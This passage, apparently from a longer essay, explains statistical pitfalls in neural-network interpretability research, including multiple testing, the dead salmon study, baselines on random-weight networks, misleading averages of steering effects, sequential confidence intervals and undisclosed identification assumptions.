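Anthropic compared its steering directions with ten random features. Other studies search a whole model for causes, testing hundreds of attention heads or tens of thousands of SAE features. In a search that large, some components will look important by chance.

### Ten thousand tests

Suppose a researcher ablates 10,000 components one at a time, and none of them affects refusal on average over all the prompts she cares about. She counts a result as a hit if chance alone would produce an effect at least that large only 1 per cent of the time. She should expect 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 hits, all of them false. If she also tests 50 components that do cause refusals and detects 40 of them, about 100 of her 140 hits (71 per cent) will be false.

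Chance findings come from the choice of prompts. A component with no route to the output always has an effect of exactly zero. But other components may raise the refusal score on some prompts and lower it on others, and a sample of a hundred prompts will usually over-represent one kind, which skews the measured average effect.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false hit at 5 per cent, the researcher would need a threshold of 0.05/10,000 = 0.000005 for each component. At that threshold, she would miss many weak causes. A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among the hits.

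Neither correction makes the reported effect sizes accurate. If each of the 10,000 estimates has a standard error of 0.1 logits, the largest will be almost 0.4 by luck, and it will probably shrink to about zero on new prompts. Researchers should therefore remeasure the effect on prompts that they didn't use to choose the component. The five copying heads that Huang selected passed this test. The ranking of all 144 heads hardly changed on the new prompts (correlation 0.974), and none of 1,000 random sets of five heads matched the selected five.

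Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, ablated many random sets of heads while a model answered questions about social groups. The share of unfair answers ranged from 64 to 100 per cent across these sets, so an unlucky comparison with a single random set could have made almost any set of heads look important.

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

Brain imaging has the same problem. A scanner divides the brain into small volumes called voxels, often about 130,000 of them, and researchers test each one for a change in signal. For *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling.

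With a common threshold of *p* < 0.001 per voxel, they found a cluster of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column. Both clusters disappeared when they corrected for the number of tests, even when they allowed an error rate of 25 per cent. Such corrections were already standard in imaging software, but only 193 of the 260 relevant studies that the journal *NeuroImage* published in 2008 used one.

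Bennett and colleagues concluded from their salmon study that researchers should correct for the number of tests they run. People often cite the study more broadly, as proof that brain imaging is unreliable. *Go Figure* traces this misreading partly to the study's only picture of the results, which shows the clusters before correction.

### Comparing a network with random ones

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists similar failures in neural networks. Researchers have used probes, SAEs, circuit searches and causal abstraction to produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper argues that correcting for multiple testing won't be enough, because the evidence often fits several explanations equally well. Testing an attention head on more prompts gives a more precise estimate of its effect, but it doesn't show which of two redundant routes is *the* mechanism.

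The first remedy it proposes is to repeat the whole analysis on networks with the same architecture and random weights. If *B* is the number of random networks, the *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 random networks, three of which match the trained one, *p* is 4/21, or 0.19.

The paper applies this test to three kinds of probe. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 20 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random networks. The third kind of probe predicted the locations of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. The random versions of this model kept the trained vectors that first encode each token, and these vectors already contained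 some geographic information. Probes on the trained network clearly did better than those on the random ones only in the last layers.

Comparing against only twenty random networks is a weak test because the lowest possible *p*-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which leaves no room to correct for testing a dozen layers. The comparison also shows only whether training made a difference. Components of a random network have real effects on its output, so a finding that fails the test may still be a true causal claim about the trained network, though one that doesn't depend on anything the network learned. *Dead Salmons* calls passing the test "a very low bar".

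More broadly, it proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would specify which questions the explanation must answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure errors. They could then check whether one explanation clearly has the lowest error, and report all the good candidates if none does.

### A reliable association is still only an association

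*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies a correction for multiple tests to SAE features. The method gives each feature an artificial partner, or knockoff, that has the same pattern of correlations with the other features but adds no information about the labels. A classifier receives both, and each feature's score is the size of its weight minus the size of its partner's. An irrelevant feature is as likely to score below zero as above it, so the number of strongly negative scores estimates how many strongly positive ones are due to chance.

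Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features of an SAE for Pythia-70M on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, and 129 passed at a false discovery rate of 10 per cent. The other 383 may still be relevant, because a feature can fail when another one carries the same information. The guarantee on the false discovery rate also assumes that the features are normally distributed, which is doubtful because their values are often exactly zero. Most importantly, the labels described the reviews and not the model's output, and Enkhbayar didn't intervene on any feature, so the results show only that the features predict sentiment.

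Ranked lists of features can be poor guides to what an intervention will do. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which the model Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A method based on activations ranked 39 features for this task. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403.

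Guo and colleagues chose that example after seeing their results, but the pattern held across four models. When ablating a single feature had some effect, a linear probe correctly predicted the direction of that effect in 17 to 35 per cent of cases. The probe read only the last token, so it predicted no change for a feature that was active only on earlier ones. Predictions from the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in the activations, were right in 91 to 97 per cent of cases.

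Ordinary runs of the first toy network couldn't show whether unit B had an effect. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if the activations never vary along some direction, data from ordinary runs are compatible with any response to a change along it.

### What an average can hide

Suppose steering raises a score by 2 on 60 prompts and lowers it by 1 on another 40. The average effect is (120 − 40)/100 = 0.8, so a researcher might report that steering raises the score, even though it lowers it on 40% of the prompts. Collecting more prompts of the same kinds would make the average more precise but wouldn't change that percentage.

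In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), every method of making steering vectors raised the average score, but 29 to 43 per cent of samples moved in the wrong direction. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports datasets in which almost half of the inputs moved in the wrong direction. Much of this variation depended on how the question presented its answer options, which was unrelated to the concept the vectors were meant to control.

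An average can also make a component's role look more general than it is. An informal post, *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, describes an SAE feature that seemed important for the whole name task in GPT-2 small but was involved only in sentences that name the giver first. The post recommends reporting the variance of an effect along with its mean. It also warns against trying different ways of splitting the data until the results look tidy, which is another form of multiple testing.

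Correlations can lead to the same mistake. Alam examined a method that selects "bias heads" from a model's answers to questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. An answer counts as unfair if the model picks a group. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the heads' scores for unfairness had a correlation of −0.95 with their scores for response length, so the method seemed to have found heads that track length. To test this, Alam asked the same questions with four kinds of prompt, including two that requested long or short answers. The selected heads' score had a correlation of −0.758 with length across all the answers, but this pattern did not hold within any one kind of prompt.

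| Prompt | Correlation of the heads' score with length | With unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | −0.679 | 0.780 |
| Reason step by step | 0.224 | 0.615 |
| Answer at length | −0.277 | 0.387 |
| Answer in one short sentence | −0.025 | 0.725 |

The overall correlation mostly reflected differences between the prompts. The last column doesn't prove that the heads track bias. Of the 60 short answers, 59 were either unfair and named a group or fair and named none, so the score could just as well reflect whether an answer named a group. Ablating the selected heads didn't reduce unfair answers either. Ablating heads chosen for the opposite label did stop the models from refusing to choose, so the experiment could detect effects of this kind.

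Reporting even a single component's effect as one number makes it look more stable than it is. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that exact causal scores vary widely from input to input and that circuit searches amplify this variation.

### Guarantees that survive repeated checking

Researchers can also mistake luck for a real effect if they check the results as they come in and stop when the results look good, because each check is another chance for a lucky result. Asiaee offers a method that gives an interval for an average effect. The interval remains valid however often researchers check the results and whenever they stop.

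She must first specify which inputs and interventions her claim covers and how she will sample them. In each trial on the name task, she draws a pair of prompts, patches the chosen heads and computes the recovery. The score has to lie between 0 and 1, so she counts any recovery below 0 as 0 and any above 1 as 1. The interval is for the average score over all the inputs and interventions she might have sampled.

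If she fixes the number of trials *n* in advance, the true average lies within

±√(log(2/*δ*) / 2*n*)

of the measured one, except with a probability of at most *δ*. For 2,000 trials and a *δ* of 0.05, this is ±0.030. To allow for a look after every trial, Asiaee replaces *δ* at trial *n* with 6*δ*/(π²*n*²). These amounts add up to *δ* over an endless series of trials, so the chance that the interval is ever wrong is still at most *δ*. The interval after 2,000 trials is now wider, at ±0.070.

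A second version narrows the interval by imagining a gambler. For each possible average *m*, she starts with one coin and bets on whether the scores will be above or below *m*. If *m* is the true average, she has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 coins, so the method rules out every *m* for which she reaches 20. It rules out wrong values quickly when the scores vary little. For circuits in GPT-2 small, the interval was about ±0.005 after 2,000 trials. One circuit of 13 heads had an average recovery of 0.972. This version needed 102 trials to certify that its recovery was at least 0.90, compared with 1,875 for the simpler version.

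The researcher may also oversample interventions that she expects to fail, as long as she gives them less weight to compensate.

The guarantee covers one average, which the researcher must choose in advance. If she scans 144 heads and reports the best, she has to divide *δ* by 144. The result also depends on the interventions she specified. Asiaee compared an image classifier with a version that kept half the units in one layer. The two networks agreed 99.0 per cent of the time when each of these units had a 10 per cent chance of taking its value from another image, but only 68.9 per cent of the time when the chance was 50 per cent.

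Limiting scores to the range from 0 to 1 can also hide opposite effects. If a patch has a recovery of 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest, the estimated average is 0.5, although the true average is 0.

Asiaee says clearly that the method estimates a quantity accurately but doesn't show that the quantity supports the causal claim, which is its largest omission. The misleading direction in the three-unit network gives full recovery for every pair of inputs. More trials would give a more precise estimate of that recovery, but they wouldn't make it any more likely that the network uses the direction.

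### Scores and the assumptions behind them

A validation score, such as recovery, only summarises what happened in the experiment. To infer from it how the network works, a researcher needs an identification assumption, a condition that must hold for the evidence to single out one causal claim among its rivals. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers often present the score as though it also established the assumption.

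| Method | Validation score | Assumption the claim needs | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in the logit difference | The patch acts through the route that the network normally uses | The patch switches on a dormant unit |
| Steering with an SAE feature | Change in behaviour | The feature is one of the network's basic units | A second SAE splits the feature into parts |
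| Probing, then ablation | Change in behaviour after ablation | The ablation removes all the information about the concept | Other neurons carry copies, so nothing changes |

The claim can be false even if the score is accurate in every row. A specificity control tests one kind of rival explanation, but it can't rule out rival explanations that predict the same difference between the component and its control.

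Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to state their identification assumptions, as econometricians do. These are the conditions under which the data would reveal a causal effect. To audit how often papers do this, one coder examined ten interpretability papers, including a search of their main texts. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating it from the assumptions, three partly separated the two, and two kept them separate. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common these practices are.

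Two coders then classified 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. They found no section on identification assumptions either, but an abstract wouldn't normally reveal one, so this is almost no evidence about the full papers. The coders agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions 57 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.26 (kappa measures agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Kappa was 0.43 on whether a paper used a score in place of an assumption, and 19 or 26 papers did so, depending on how Lin and Liu settled the disagreements. Lin and Liu take the low agreement on disclosure as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but vague coding rules could also explain it.

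A paper may test its assumptions without having a section that states them. Wang and colleagues found backup heads, which are direct evidence about routes to the answer outside their main circuit for the name task, but Lin and Liu criticise them for not stating whether the circuit includes every route. Lin and Liu also write that the study patched ten attention heads, whereas its circuit has 26.

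Independently of the counts, they propose that researchers who make a causal claim list their assumptions with the evidence for each, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. They accept that such lists could become a formality and suggest that reviewers look for assumptions that a result could contradict.

### When a method already works

Someone who only wants to control a model may see no need for this. Steering vectors can make models refuse requests, and concepts extracted from a chess program have improved grandmasters' play. Joshi and colleagues discuss a version of this view that Neel Nanda and colleagues put forward in 2025. As they describe it, Nanda's group would choose measurable tasks where success advances an ultimate goal, and judge interpretability methods by their results on those tasks.

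Joshi and colleagues answer that success on one task may not carry over to another. Edits to a model's knowledge can fail when someone rephrases the question, and probes can fail on new kinds of data. A good result on a test task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed on the test but fail at the goal. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but that a magnet would distinguish. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, researchers can't tell which one a direction represents, but they can predict that the direction may fail on text where one changes without the other.

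This is a good answer for anyone who relies on a method in untested situations, as people who make safety claims usually must. It has less force against an engineer who tests a steering vector on every kind of prompt she will use it for, because she doesn't need to know why it works. Identification doesn't guarantee success either, since an assumption that held for the old prompts may fail for new ones. But a researcher who has stated the assumption knows what to check.

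Joshi and colleagues require different levels of precision for different purposes. A yes-or-no classifier can work with activations that mix several concepts if a linear formula can still separate the two classes. Steering may only require finding the right group of directions, without telling its members apart. Editing one piece of knowledge requires finding the individual direction, as does claiming that this direction, rather than another in the group, caused a behaviour.
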